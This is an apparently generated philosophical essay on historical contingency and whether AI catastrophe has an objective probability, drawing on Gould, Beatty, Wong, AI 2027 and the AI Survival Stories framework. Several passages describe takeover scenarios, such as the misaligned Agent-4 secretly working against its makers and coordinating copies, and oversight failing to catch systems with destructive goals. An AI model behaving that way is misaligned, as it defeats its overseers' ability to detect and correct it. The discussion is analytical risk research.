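# Historical contingency and the objective probability of AI catastrophe

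## Two meanings of historical contingency, and what an objective probability would be

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control, caused by artificial intelligence. Many people who work on AI estimate the probability of one, which they call P(doom), short for "probability of doom". People repeat these estimates as if they were measurements. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites this estimate alongside a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

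Critics go further than Hinton. Wright (2026) objects in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* that nobody has a formula for such odds, so the figures are hunches presented as statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction through AI is "an event like no other", so past cases give no basis for calculating its probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a figure of 15% is a statement about the speaker, even though it sounds like one about the world.

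One version of the objection is based on historical contingency. Whether a catastrophe happens will depend on a long series of decisions and accidents, many of which could go either way. On this view, an event this contingent has no true probability to estimate.

The word "contingent" is used loosely. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* finds it used to mean "true in only some possible worlds", "depends on" and "due to chance", and quotes the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem on the "pronounced tendency to conflate the concepts of chance and contingency". Dresow (2023), in *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar*, reports that scientists, historians and philosophers discussed historical contingency for a week without settling what it is. On Dresow's account, calling an event contingent means at least that it could have been otherwise, but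 in debates about evolution the word also suggests that the event was unlikely and needed many details to line up.

The minimal meaning is too weak to support the critics. A coin that lands heads could have landed tails, but nobody concludes that the toss had no probability. If contingency removes a probability, some more specific feature of history must be responsible. The best-known attempt to identify such a feature comes from the study of fossils.

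### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils more than 500 million years old, as holding a great variety of animal body plans, most of which later vanished. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates, including humans. Stranger creatures such as *Opabinia* and *Wiwaxia* left no descendants. Perhaps the survivors were better adapted, or perhaps they survived by chance among forms that were equally fit in different ways.

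Gould proposed a thought experiment to tell these apart. Suppose we rewind the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, erase everything that came afterwards, and let the tape run again. If every replay looks much like the original, then what happened more or less had to happen. Gould expected the opposite. In a passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* quotes, he wrote that the chance of anything like human intelligence appearing in a replay "becomes vanishingly small". At least in this passage, Gould treated a contingent outcome as one with a low probability, rather than one that has no probability.

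Specialists have since criticized the fossil evidence. In *This View of Contingent Life*, Wong notes that the Burgess animals may have been less varied than Gould believed, and that Gould never properly justified his claim that survival was a lottery. The thought experiment is still useful despite these problems, because its main use has been to clarify what it would mean for history to be contingent.

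Gould, however, wavered on that point. In some passages he replays the tape "from an identical starting point". In others he tells the reader to "Alter any early event, ever so slightly", and see evolution take a different course. Wong (2020), in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, quotes passages of both kinds and suspects that Gould saw no important difference between them.

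The philosopher John Beatty has spent years on the distinction between identical and altered replays of history. In an identical replay, any difference in the outcome has to arise by chance along the way, whereas in an altered replay the experimenter introduces a difference at the start. Rewinding to the moment *Pikaia* survived and having it die instead would show how much its survival mattered to later life, but not whether it survived by luck. Beatty, in the 2017 post *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, therefore takes the identical replay to be the one Gould intended, and points out that Gould's "key experiment" starts with the Burgess animals all still alive. Similarly, each version of the story in the film *Run Lola Run* begins from the same phone call, and small chance encounters afterwards lead to a different ending.

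### Beatty's two senses

*Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty 2006), which predates the post, made the distinction standard. It separates two meanings of contingency that Gould had conflated.

In the unpredictability sense, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. From an ancestral state A, evolution may arrive at O or O′, and nothing in A guarantees either. Beatty illustrates this with a computer simulation of genetic drift, the random change in a gene's frequency that occurs because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Populations of 100 start with the same gene frequency and, without natural selection, end up with different ones. The label is a little unfortunate because "unpredictability" sounds like a fact about forecasters, a complaint Wong attributes to the philosopher Derek Turner. This sense of contingency concerns how the process behaves, regardless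 of who observes it.

In the causal-dependence sense, an outcome is contingent if it would have been different had particular earlier events been different, so that evolution reaches O from A but O′ from A′. Beatty explains this with a case that lacks such dependence, a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble would have ended up there from any starting point inside the rim, so nobody could tell from its resting place where it began. Whales differ from the marble because their bodies show which ancestors they had. Neither whales nor fish have legs, which suits animals that swim all day. But whales descend from four-legged animals and still have a rudimentary pelvis, which natural selection has not completely erased. Similar demands produced different bodies because they acted on different ancestors.

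Neither sense implies the other. A combination lock opens only if someone has entered the right code, and it opens every time they do, so the outcome depends fully on what came before but does not vary from the same start. A well-thrown die varies from one throw to the next but hardly depends on which face was up in the hand. Scientists still confuse the two senses. Beatty quotes a study of Caribbean lizards by Jonathan Losos and colleagues, which opens with the theory that unique past events strongly influence later evolution, with the corollary that repeated evolutionary events would turn out radically differently. The corollary does not follow if it refers to identical starting conditions. When Beatty asked, Losos confirmed that it should refer to different ones.

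The two senses even describe opposite effects. Random mutation and the order in which mutations arise make the future depend less on the past, while constraints inherited from ancestors make it depend more. Together, these effects rule out the view that natural selection drives every lineage in a given environment to one predictable result, wherever it starts.

The two meanings are compatible, and Beatty combines them in a definition that he thinks also figures prominently in the philosophy of history. A sequence of events is historically contingent if the earlier states are "necessary or strongly necessary" for the outcome but "insufficient" to bring it about. Without the earlier states, the outcome would not happen, or very probably would not, and even with them it might not. *Replaying Evolution*, in American Scientist, quotes a shorter formulation by Beatty, in which history matters when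 the future depends on a past "that was not bound to happen, but did".

Beatty later changed the labels, and Ereshefsky and Turner (2019) set out the newer pair in *Historicity and explanation*. An event is "contingent upon" earlier events when it depends on them, and "contingent per se" when it might not have happened, or might have happened differently. In a branching tree, history might start at A and go to B1, although it could have gone to B2, and then go from B1 to C1, although it could have gone to C2. C1 is then contingent upon B1, and both B1 and C1 are contingent per se.

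Both labels apply fairly easily to AI. A catastrophe would be contingent upon a company's decision to release a system if it would not have happened without that release. It would be contingent per se if the same release into the same world could have led either to catastrophe or to nothing much. A critic who says that the future of AI is contingent may mean either, and the two claims could have quite different consequences for the probability of catastrophe.

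### Chance, credence, frequency and determinism

The other half of the critics' argument is about the phrase "true probability". The word "probability" has three different meanings, and only some of the things it refers to could be true in the sense the critics want.

A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. In an example from *Not Even Wrong*, someone who gives a meeting a 50% chance of being a waste of time is reporting a level of confidence, without consulting a record of past meetings. The usual formal requirement is coherence, so a person can't give rain a 30% chance and dry weather an 80% chance on the same afternoon. But one researcher can give AI catastrophe a 5% chance and another can give it 50%, and both can be coherent.

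A frequency is a proportion in a series of events. The same essay describes how John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records in 1662 to find that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, a figure anyone with the same records could check.

An objective chance is a probability that does not depend on anyone's beliefs or evidence. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (2024) defines objective probability as something that features of the world determine and that does not vary from person to person. Philosophers call the objective chance of one particular event a single-case chance. The standard example is a radioactive atom, which, on the usual reading of physics, has a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life. The paper also takes from the philosopher David Lewis the idea that objective chance constrains belief. Anyone who accepts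 that the objective chance of an event is zero must also give it a credence of zero, but a credence of zero does not determine the chance. If AI catastrophe has an objective chance, a P(doom) figure can be right or wrong about it.

Cosmos Institute argues that AI catastrophe has no objective probability. Its essay defines objective probability as the ratio of how often something happened to how often it might have happened. Human extinction has never happened and cannot be repeated, so there is no ratio to compute. This is a good argument against a probability based on frequencies, but not against single-case chance. A given atom also decays only once, and physicists still give its decay a probability. However, they learned that probability by watching enormous numbers of atoms of the same kind, and we have no similar worlds in which to watch AI catastrophes. The atom example therefore shows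 that a one-off event can have a chance, but not how anyone would find out the chance of an AI catastrophe.

If determinism is true, the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later, so an identical replay of Gould's tape would give an identical history. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, writing on Bayesian Spectacles, concludes that human intelligence would then be certain to reappear. He lists three ways to rescue the experiment, and each yields a different sort of probability. The first is to deny determinism, perhaps by appeal to quantum mechanics, in which case the outcomes of replays may have real chances. The second is to vary the starting point by amounts too small for a human observer to notice and count how often human-like intelligence appears, which gives a proportion across many slightly different worlds. The third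 is to ask how plausible the outcome would seem to an observer who does not know what happened, which gives a credence.

Philosophers disagree about how much indeterminism the idea of contingency needs. Beatty accepts that replays of Gould's tape of life could differ by chance, and suggests that Gould accepted this too. Ereshefsky and Turner prefer to stay neutral on determinism. They observe that a fair coin has a probability of 0.5, understood as a frequency, even if countless microphysical influences fix the result of each toss. Philosophers have long disputed whether that 0.5 is a fact about the coin or only reflects ignorance of those influences, and the dispute matters a good deal for the probability of AI catastrophe.

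### Four questions to put to each kind of contingency

Someone who says "it has no true probability" could thus be denying any of several things. We can distinguish them by asking four questions, whose answers may depend on the kind of contingency.

AI catastrophe may have an objective probability that nobody can discover, or it may have no objective probability at all. Zero and one count as probabilities here, so a determinist who holds that the chance of catastrophe is already one or the other, and that nobody knows which, still accepts that the probability exists.

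The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability "canonical" if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. By the post's account, the probability of an asteroid impact is canonical because data on orbits lead every sensible model to a similar estimate. The post argues that the probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical, and that any estimate of it reflects the forecaster's choice of framework. If that is right, there might be many defensible estimates rather than one.

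The last test is whether the probability stays nearly the same when the assumed starting conditions change slightly. Every forecast starts from an inexact description of the present. If correcting a detail too small to measure would move the probability from 5% to 60%, the number might exist but would be useless. A probability is stable if it exists as a single number, holds under any reasonable description, and barely moves when the starting conditions shift slightly.

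Whether a probability stays constant over time is a separate question from whether it is stable, as the branching tree shows. The philosopher Eric Desjardins attaches probabilities to branches of this kind, and Ereshefsky and Turner work through a case in which the steps from A to B1 and from B1 to C1 each have a probability of 0.5. The probability of C1 is therefore 0.25 at A and rises to 0.5 once history reaches B1. If history had gone to B2 instead, the probability would have dropped to zero. Estimates of 25% at A and 50% at B1 would both be correct.

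## Dependence on particular earlier events

Suppose an AI catastrophe would happen only if a certain company released a certain system. The catastrophe would then causally depend on the release, in Beatty's sense. It would still have a probability, but one conditional on the release.

Write A for the release and O for the catastrophe, and let P(O | A) stand for the probability of O given that A has happened. The total probability of O is an average over the two ways history can go, each weighted by its own probability:

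P(O) = P(O | A) × P(A) + P(O | not A) × P(not A)

If an outcome O cannot happen without an earlier event A, the probability of O is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of O given A. O therefore cannot be more probable than A. For example, suppose a catastrophe can happen only after a release. If the chance of release is 50%, and the chance of catastrophe after a release is 20%, the probability of catastrophe is 10%. If A is only what Beatty calls "strongly necessary", O could happen without A but would be very unlikely to, so this possibility adds little to the total probability.

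### Chains and alternative routes

In Wong's longer example, an event A1 has a probability of 0.4. If A1 happens, B1 follows with probability 0.3, and if B1 happens, the outcome O1 follows with probability 0.6. The initial probability of O1 is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072. It rises to 0.18 once A1 has happened, and to 0.6 once B1 has. Each additional uncertain event that an outcome depends on lowers its initial probability.

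The number of steps in a story depends partly on how finely the storyteller divides it, so a catastrophe need not be improbable just because many things have to go wrong first. As Wong notes, other events may lie between B1 and O1, and the 0.6 already accounts for them. Splitting that step in two would give two probabilities that multiply to 0.6, so the total would stay at 0.072.

History may also reach the same outcome by other routes. Wong adds two more routes to O1, multiplies the probabilities along each, and sums the results, which raises the total from 0.072 to 0.14. The step from B1 to O1 still has a probability of 0.6, because adding other routes doesn't change it. Summing the probabilities is valid as long as the routes are mutually exclusive, so that no history is counted twice.

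Extra routes to O1 also make it less dependent on A1. When there was only one route, O1 could not happen without A1. Suppose the two new routes start from something other than A1, and contribute 0.068 of O1's total probability of 0.14, all of it in the 60% of histories that lack A1. O1 then has a probability of about 0.11 in those histories, against 0.18 in histories with A1, so preventing A1 would cut the probability of O1 by only about a fifth. Similarly, stopping one company from releasing a dangerous AI system helps a great deal if nobody else could build one, but much less if several rivals are a few months behind.

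### Necessary events that were bound to happen

Wong thinks an outcome can depend on an earlier event and still be inevitable, so dependence alone doesn't show that the outcome could easily have been different, as people often argue. Wong draws on Ben-Menahem's distinction, from the philosophy of history, between whether an event was necessary for an outcome, whether it was enough to produce the outcome, and whether the event itself had to happen. Perhaps wings can evolve only in animals with a certain body plan. If every evolutionary history produces that body plan, and the body plan always leads to wings, then wings depend on the body plan but are also inevitable. The probability of the body plan, P(A), and the probability of wings given the body plan, P(O | A), are both 1, so the probability of wings, which is their product, is also 1.

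In Wong's example, every train from London to Paris has to pass through Lille. Arriving in Paris then depends on passing through Lille, but passengers nearly always arrive if they follow the signs and engineers maintain the tracks. Wong calls the probability that a system follows a given path "trajectory propensity". This differs from "counterfactual robustness", the extent to which an outcome would survive changes in earlier conditions, for instance because several paths lead to it.

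An outcome can have very little robustness and still be almost certain. Wong adapts the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a marble in a bowl by giving the bowl two hollows, one on the left and one on the right. The marble settles in the hollow on the side where it is dropped, so the result now depends on the starting point. But if the person dropping the marble is right-handed and always uses the right side, it will end up in the right-hand hollow practically every time.

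Wong also gives a biological example. Life as we know it uses four particular chemical bases in RNA, and might have been very different with others. Yet some studies suggest that formamide, a simple compound that was plentiful on the early Earth, tends to produce exactly those four. If so, the bases were likely to appear, even though a great deal depended on them.

Beatty has adopted a similar view. According to Wong, Beatty and Carrera accepted in a 2011 paper that dependence alone does not make an outcome chancy, and added the requirement that the earlier events were unpredictable. Wong instead defines contingency directly as an objective probability strictly between zero and one.

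The same point applies to many claims about AI. Suppose a catastrophe would require companies to compete to build ever more powerful systems. There may never have been a realistic prospect of the industry developing without that competition, so to judge how avoidable the catastrophe was, we would also have to know how likely the competition was.

### An antecedent with no chance

Wong considers the objection that the distinction in the two-hollow bowl example is only a matter of how we describe the system, since we could include the dropper's right-handedness in the description. Wong replies that we would then need the probability that the dropper is right-handed. On this view, whatever we count as the starting conditions will have some probability.

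Wong assumes without argument that every necessary antecedent has an objective probability. If one has no probability, as opposed to a probability of zero, the multiplication is missing a factor, and critics of P(doom) have a possible objection.

If an earlier event A has no objective probability, the effect on the probability of catastrophe depends on how much difference A makes. Any probability for A would put the total between P(O | not A) and P(O | A). If catastrophe has a probability of 58% without A and 62% with it, the total lies between those figures, and the missing probability hardly matters. If the figures are 1% and 90%, we can say only that the total lies between them. An event without a chance can therefore leave the probability of an AI catastrophe largely undetermined only if the catastrophe depends heavily on that event. Whether any such events exist is a question for later,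 but people who write about AI disagree a good deal about how much depends on any one event.

### A vote of six to four

In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), nearly everything depends on one decision. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has a model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Researchers find circumstantial evidence that it is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company's leaders. A Chinese competitor is two months behind.

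*AI 2027* splits into two endings at this point. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans stay in control. In the other, OpenBrain races ahead and AI eventually kills everyone. If two of the six members who voted to slow down had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–4 against it.

The scenario is weak evidence that the real future depends on an event like this vote. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. They explored many other branches and say they are not attached to this one. The two endings show that the authors find both believable, but the scenario gives no probability for the vote.

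The vote alone is not enough to save humanity in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain also has to stop the copies of Agent-4 from coordinating, catch them contradicting one another, and replace them with a model whose reasoning people can read. The people who then control the most powerful AI in the world must not use it to seize power. Even then, a post by Rodriguez and Cox on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the scenario as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

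The probability of a vote to slow down would depend on earlier events. In *AI 2027*, the other companies trail OpenBrain by three to nine months. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead places two strong rivals only one month behind, and also revisits OpenBrain's decision to shut Agent-4 down. A committee with a one-month lead would have more to lose by pausing, and might well vote against slowing down.

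Kokotajlo and colleagues clearly think that such decisions matter. In July 2026, they called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (Axios, *First look*, 2026), a recommendation that would have little point if most paths led to the same outcome. Their follow-up scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depicts such a deal, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment.

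### The technology may arrive anyway

Other writers think particular decisions matter far less. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI able to replace human workers entirely is coming whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

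Much of their evidence is about simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Separate civilizations also converge. When the Aztecs and the Spanish met in 1519, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax-collecting bureaucracies.

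Barnett and colleagues also discuss apparent exceptions. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because other fuels do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence that restraint will last. They expect attempts to forgo AI to fail because it offers a large advantage quickly.

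In Wong's terms, this is a claim about counterfactual robustness. Without Bell, the telephone would still have come from Gray. The examples support that claim well, but they are weaker evidence that every important technology gets invented, because a list of successful inventions leaves out whatever people could have built but never did.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* gives some of the missing cases. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, argues that people can at least choose the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing defences before the weapons they protect against. Solar and wind power became competitive with fossil fuels after years of subsidies, which began when they were not yet competitive. Drago also objects that the Mechanize thesis is impossible to refute, because if a technology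 fails to appear, the thesis's defenders can say that it is late or not decisive enough.

That complaint is fair against the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. But Barnett and colleagues could fall back on the more modest claim that AI is too useful for every country to give up. Kulveit has a better reply to that claim in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, where he points out that humanity's ability to act as a coordinated agent could change. If it did, past failures to restrain a technology would be a poor guide to how future attempts will go.

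Even if Mechanize is right about the technology, that would not mean catastrophe is coming. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is desirable and expect it to bring longer lives and great material abundance. They also accept that people can delay a technology, and a delay could matter enormously if researchers used the time to make AI safe.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who is also a technological determinist, uses the British Empire to illustrate how differently an inevitable outcome can come about. The empire was going to lose its colonies because it could not afford to keep them, but America became independent rapidly, Canada and Australia gradually, and India amid violence that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The reply applies the same reasoning to automation, which may be certain to arrive while its consequences remain open.

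Drago cites Barnett's earlier guess that there was a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Mechanize answers that governments, investments or charity could support people who no longer earn enough. Drago objects that everything would then depend on "a single, critical moment of moral altruism", after power had already become concentrated. The example shows how a decision could still matter even if nobody could have avoided the developments leading up to it, though low wages are not themselves an AI catastrophe.

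### The catastrophe may happen anyway

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humanity will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They do not claim to know when or how this would happen, because they think the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it.

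It is sometimes reasonable to forecast an outcome without forecasting the path to it. Nobody can trace in advance every turn of a marble rolling around a bowl, but the bowl's shape makes it easy to predict where the marble will stop. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast about AI depends on a similar constraint. They think training would almost never produce a superintelligence with goals that leave room for humans. Someone who thinks engineers can control what goals a system acquires will see two possible outcomes, and will expect earlier conditions to determine which one occurs.

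Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is also conditional. They think the probability of catastrophe is close to 1 if someone builds superintelligence, so on their view the overall probability is roughly the probability that someone builds it. A decision to stop could still greatly reduce that probability. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would be pointless if they thought catastrophe was inevitable.

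If Mechanize were right that the technology is unavoidable, Yudkowsky and Soares were right about what it would do, and full automation led to superintelligence, catastrophe would be nearly certain. But Barnett and colleagues reject the pessimism, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the technology can be stopped. The two claims need separate arguments, since evidence about Bell's telephone has no bearing on whether AI systems would want to kill anyone.

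### Doom as the failure of every survival story

Forecasters who want a number have to combine their answers to these questions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories* by listing the ways humanity might survive. They define doom as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of human autonomy. They exclude cases in which AI holds political control but leaves people much freedom in their personal lives, though some of those cases would count as AI catastrophes in the sense used here. They consider the next few thousand years.

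"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity could survive. In the technical plateau story, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard. In the cultural plateau story, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy us. In the oversight story, some systems have goals that would lead them to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

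Any one of these is enough for survival, so doom requires all four to fail. Its probability is the chance that there is no technical plateau, multiplied by the chance that there is no cultural plateau given no technical plateau, and so on through alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails.

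They then work out the result for several imaginary forecasters. The table shows the chance each assigns to a story, given that the earlier stories have failed.

| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
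| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Doom** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, which multiplies to a factor of 6,561 on the probability of doom. Even a single forecaster who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance gets a wide range for the probability of doom, from about 32% to 81%.

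Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that doom has a probability of at least 5%. If you give the two plateaus a combined chance of 80%, keeping doom below 5% requires giving alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of succeeding if the plateaus fail. They consider this a demanding standard, but someone impressed by progress in alignment might comfortably assign a chance that high. The 5% figure therefore depends on a judgment about how serious the obstacles to each story are.

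The conditional probabilities are also easy to get wrong. An estimate of the chance that oversight succeeds has to assume that powerful AI exists and alignment has already failed. Cappelen and colleagues note that conflict between humans and AI would make both alignment and oversight harder. A forecaster who estimates oversight's chances in general will probably underestimate the risk of doom.

The four stories also depend on history to different degrees. A technical plateau depends mostly on what science allows. If an insurmountable barrier exists, it exists already, and a 10% estimate expresses ignorance about that fact. A cultural plateau depends on what people do, and perhaps on accidents that persuade them to do it.

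Cappelen and colleagues imagine a case in which a catastrophe depends on an earlier successful rescue. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the disaster might have led to a ban. The case is hypothetical, and they admit that large accidents do not always lead to bans, but it shows that a catastrophe can depend on events that do not look dangerous at the time.

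Over thousands of years, particular events might matter much less. Oversight has to keep working, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks will build up as AI gains new capabilities that old safety methods can't handle. For example, if the risk were a constant 0.1% a year and each year were independent, the chance of at least one fatal failure over 3,000 years would be about 95%. Some failure would be almost certain, even though humanity could have avoided any particular one. The argument weakens if the risk falls quickly enough, but Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would.

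In a published commentary, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of stories may be incomplete. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, and none could take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues classify this as a special case of oversight. Dung thinks that classification fits poorly, since humans might have no control over these systems. A fifth category for "anything else" would not help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of.

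Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the probability of doom. More traditional arguments start from ways AI could destroy humanity and are likely to miss some, so they give a lower bound. Dung suggests using both, and treating a lower bound above the upper one as a sign of error. Using bounds allows for missing stories, but the survival method gives an upper bound only if its other estimates are right. A forecaster who overestimates the chances of alignment could still underestimate the probability of doom.

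### When the route makes no difference

The total probability of catastrophe is an average over the possible paths from here, so it lies between the probabilities on the best and worst paths. If catastrophe has at least a 97% probability on every path, the total is at least 97%, however likely each path is, and even if the outcomes of some turning points have no objective probability. Likewise, if catastrophe has at most a 3% probability on every path, the total is at most 3%.

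A few exceptional paths would change little, provided history is unlikely to take them. There are infinitely many possible histories, so we cannot compare paths simply by counting them, and Wong suggests using a probability measure instead. An outcome has a stable probability near 1 if nearly all paths, weighted by such a measure, lead to it, and near 0 if almost none do. Yudkowsky and Soares may be wrong about superintelligence, but the fact that the route to it will be full of accidents is not enough to refute them.

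Probabilities in the middle are more vulnerable. A 50% chance of catastrophe might mean that every path carries a 50% risk, so the probabilities of the paths don't matter. It might also mean that half the probability lies on paths that lead to certain catastrophe and half on paths that are perfectly safe. The 50% figure is then only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to the paths. Suppose the committee's vote in *AI 2027* settled whether there was a catastrophe, and a vote for a slowdown would prevent it. If a slowdown had a 60% chance of winning, the probability of catastrophe would be 40%. If it had a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 10%. If such a vote has no objective probability, no fact would make one figure more accurate than the other.

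## Different outcomes from the same starting point

Suppose a company releases an AI system and catastrophe follows, but in a replay from what seems to be the same moment, it doesn't. The outcome is then contingent in Beatty's unpredictability sense. How this affects the probability of catastrophe depends on why the two runs differ. The laws of nature may leave the outcome open, or the runs may have started from situations that differed in a detail nobody noticed. People also call an outcome unpredictable when every replay would go the same way but they don't know which way that is.

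Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, imagines a physicist, Sally, who prepares silver atoms in the same way and sends them between magnets that deflect each atom up or down. Most go up, but some go down. The laws of Sally's world are indeterministic, and nothing about an atom beforehand settles which way it will go. Still, the next atom has a high objective chance of going up.

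If the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, AI catastrophe can have an objective probability even if nobody can predict whether it will happen. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) describes a toy universe in which a single particle moves one step left or right at each moment, with a chance of ½ each way. After 20 steps it could have taken any of about a million paths. Nobody could predict which, but each path has a probability of exactly 1 in 2²⁰. Similarly, the complete state of our world today might give AI catastrophe a chance of, say, 12%, even if nobody could work that out. This assumes that the laws of nature assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, which indeterministic laws need not do. Physicists also disagree about whether the laws of our world are indeterministic.

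Emery then describes a second world, in which each atom either has or lacks some feature F, and the laws make all the atoms with F, and only those, go up. Sally's counterpart cannot detect F. She sees the same pattern of results as Sally and makes the same predictions. Her atoms seem the same to her, but some have F and others don't.

Beatty's original account of unpredictability allows for hidden differences of this kind. Beatty wrote of "initially indistinguishable ancestral environments", attributed the different outcomes to mutation and other chance events along the way, and denied that the account implied "any mysterious sort of indeterminism". Wong finds it "somewhat of a mystery" why those events would turn out differently if the replays were truly identical, but they easily could if there were hidden differences between the replays.

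Sometimes an outcome is unpredictable only because we are ignorant of the facts. List and Pivato give the example of watching a recording of an old football match. At half-time you might give your team a 2/3 probability of winning, although the match ended years ago. To identify such cases, they propose asking whether the probability would become 0 or 1 if you learned the complete history up to now. It would for the recorded match, but they think it would not for a match being played tomorrow.

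Some of the uncertainty about AI is clearly not chance by this test. If engineers have trained a system and cannot tell whether it has dangerous goals, a 30% probability that it does is a credence about something already true or false. Whether the system will later cause a catastrophe is harder to classify in the hidden-differences case, where details we can't see fix the outcome. A 30% probability of catastrophe might then be a chance, or it might again reflect only our ignorance.

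### A lottery among lineages

Derek Turner's reading of Gould seems to avoid this question. As McConwell and Currie explain in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, Beatty looked for contingency mainly in mutation, which changes individual populations. Turner looks at a much larger scale and defines evolutionary contingency as "the random or unbiased sorting of entire lineages", meaning that some branches of the tree of life survive and others die out for reasons unrelated to how well they suit their environments.

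Sorting can be unbiased even if every extinction has a cause. An asteroid may deterministically kill off a group of animals regardless of how well adapted they were. Turner therefore holds that this kind of randomness does not depend on whether the world is deterministic. He adds that the process must also be unconstrained, because a random process can have an inevitable result. McConwell and Currie imagine that once the number of lineages reaches some maximum, lineages start going extinct in random order until none are left.

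Turner and Beatty may not really disagree. McConwell and Currie suggest that the two may be explaining patterns at different scales, and report that Turner is willing to count sources of contingency at both. But scale matters for testing Gould's claim. In 1995 Travisano and colleagues used populations of bacteria to measure how much chance, history and adaptation each contribute to evolution. Turner objects that such an experiment leaves out the sorting of whole lineages, so it can't measure how much of that sorting is random.

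On Turner's reading, contingency is a source of objective probabilities. Suppose ten companies are racing to build a dangerous kind of AI, and three of them are careless. If the race works like a fair lottery, the probability that a careless company wins is 3 in 10. If carelessness makes a company faster, the lottery is biased and the probability is higher but still objective. Someone would still have to show that the race resembles a lottery.

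### Contingency as a degree of probability

Wong defines an outcome as contingent if its objective probability is strictly between 0 and 1 over a stated range of scenarios. The less probable the outcome is within that range, the more contingent it is. Oddly, this means that if AI catastrophe has a probability of 5%, catastrophe is highly contingent and avoiding it is hardly contingent at all, although both depend on the same events.

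Wong calls the range of scenarios the "modal range". It can include imaginary scenarios as well as real ones, and changing it can change how contingent an outcome is. Wong illustrates this with a long-running experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*. Twelve initially identical populations grew in a medium containing citrate, which they could not use as food. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so Blount and colleagues could thaw that population's ancestors and let them evolve again. Only samples from after about generation 20,000 regained the ability, apparently because a rare mutation had occurred around then. The ability is more probable, and so less contingent, in replays that begin after the mutation than in replays that begin before it.

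In the same way, AI catastrophe could have a very different probability across replays from 1950 than across replays from today. As Wong says, choosing a modal range means choosing a reference class.

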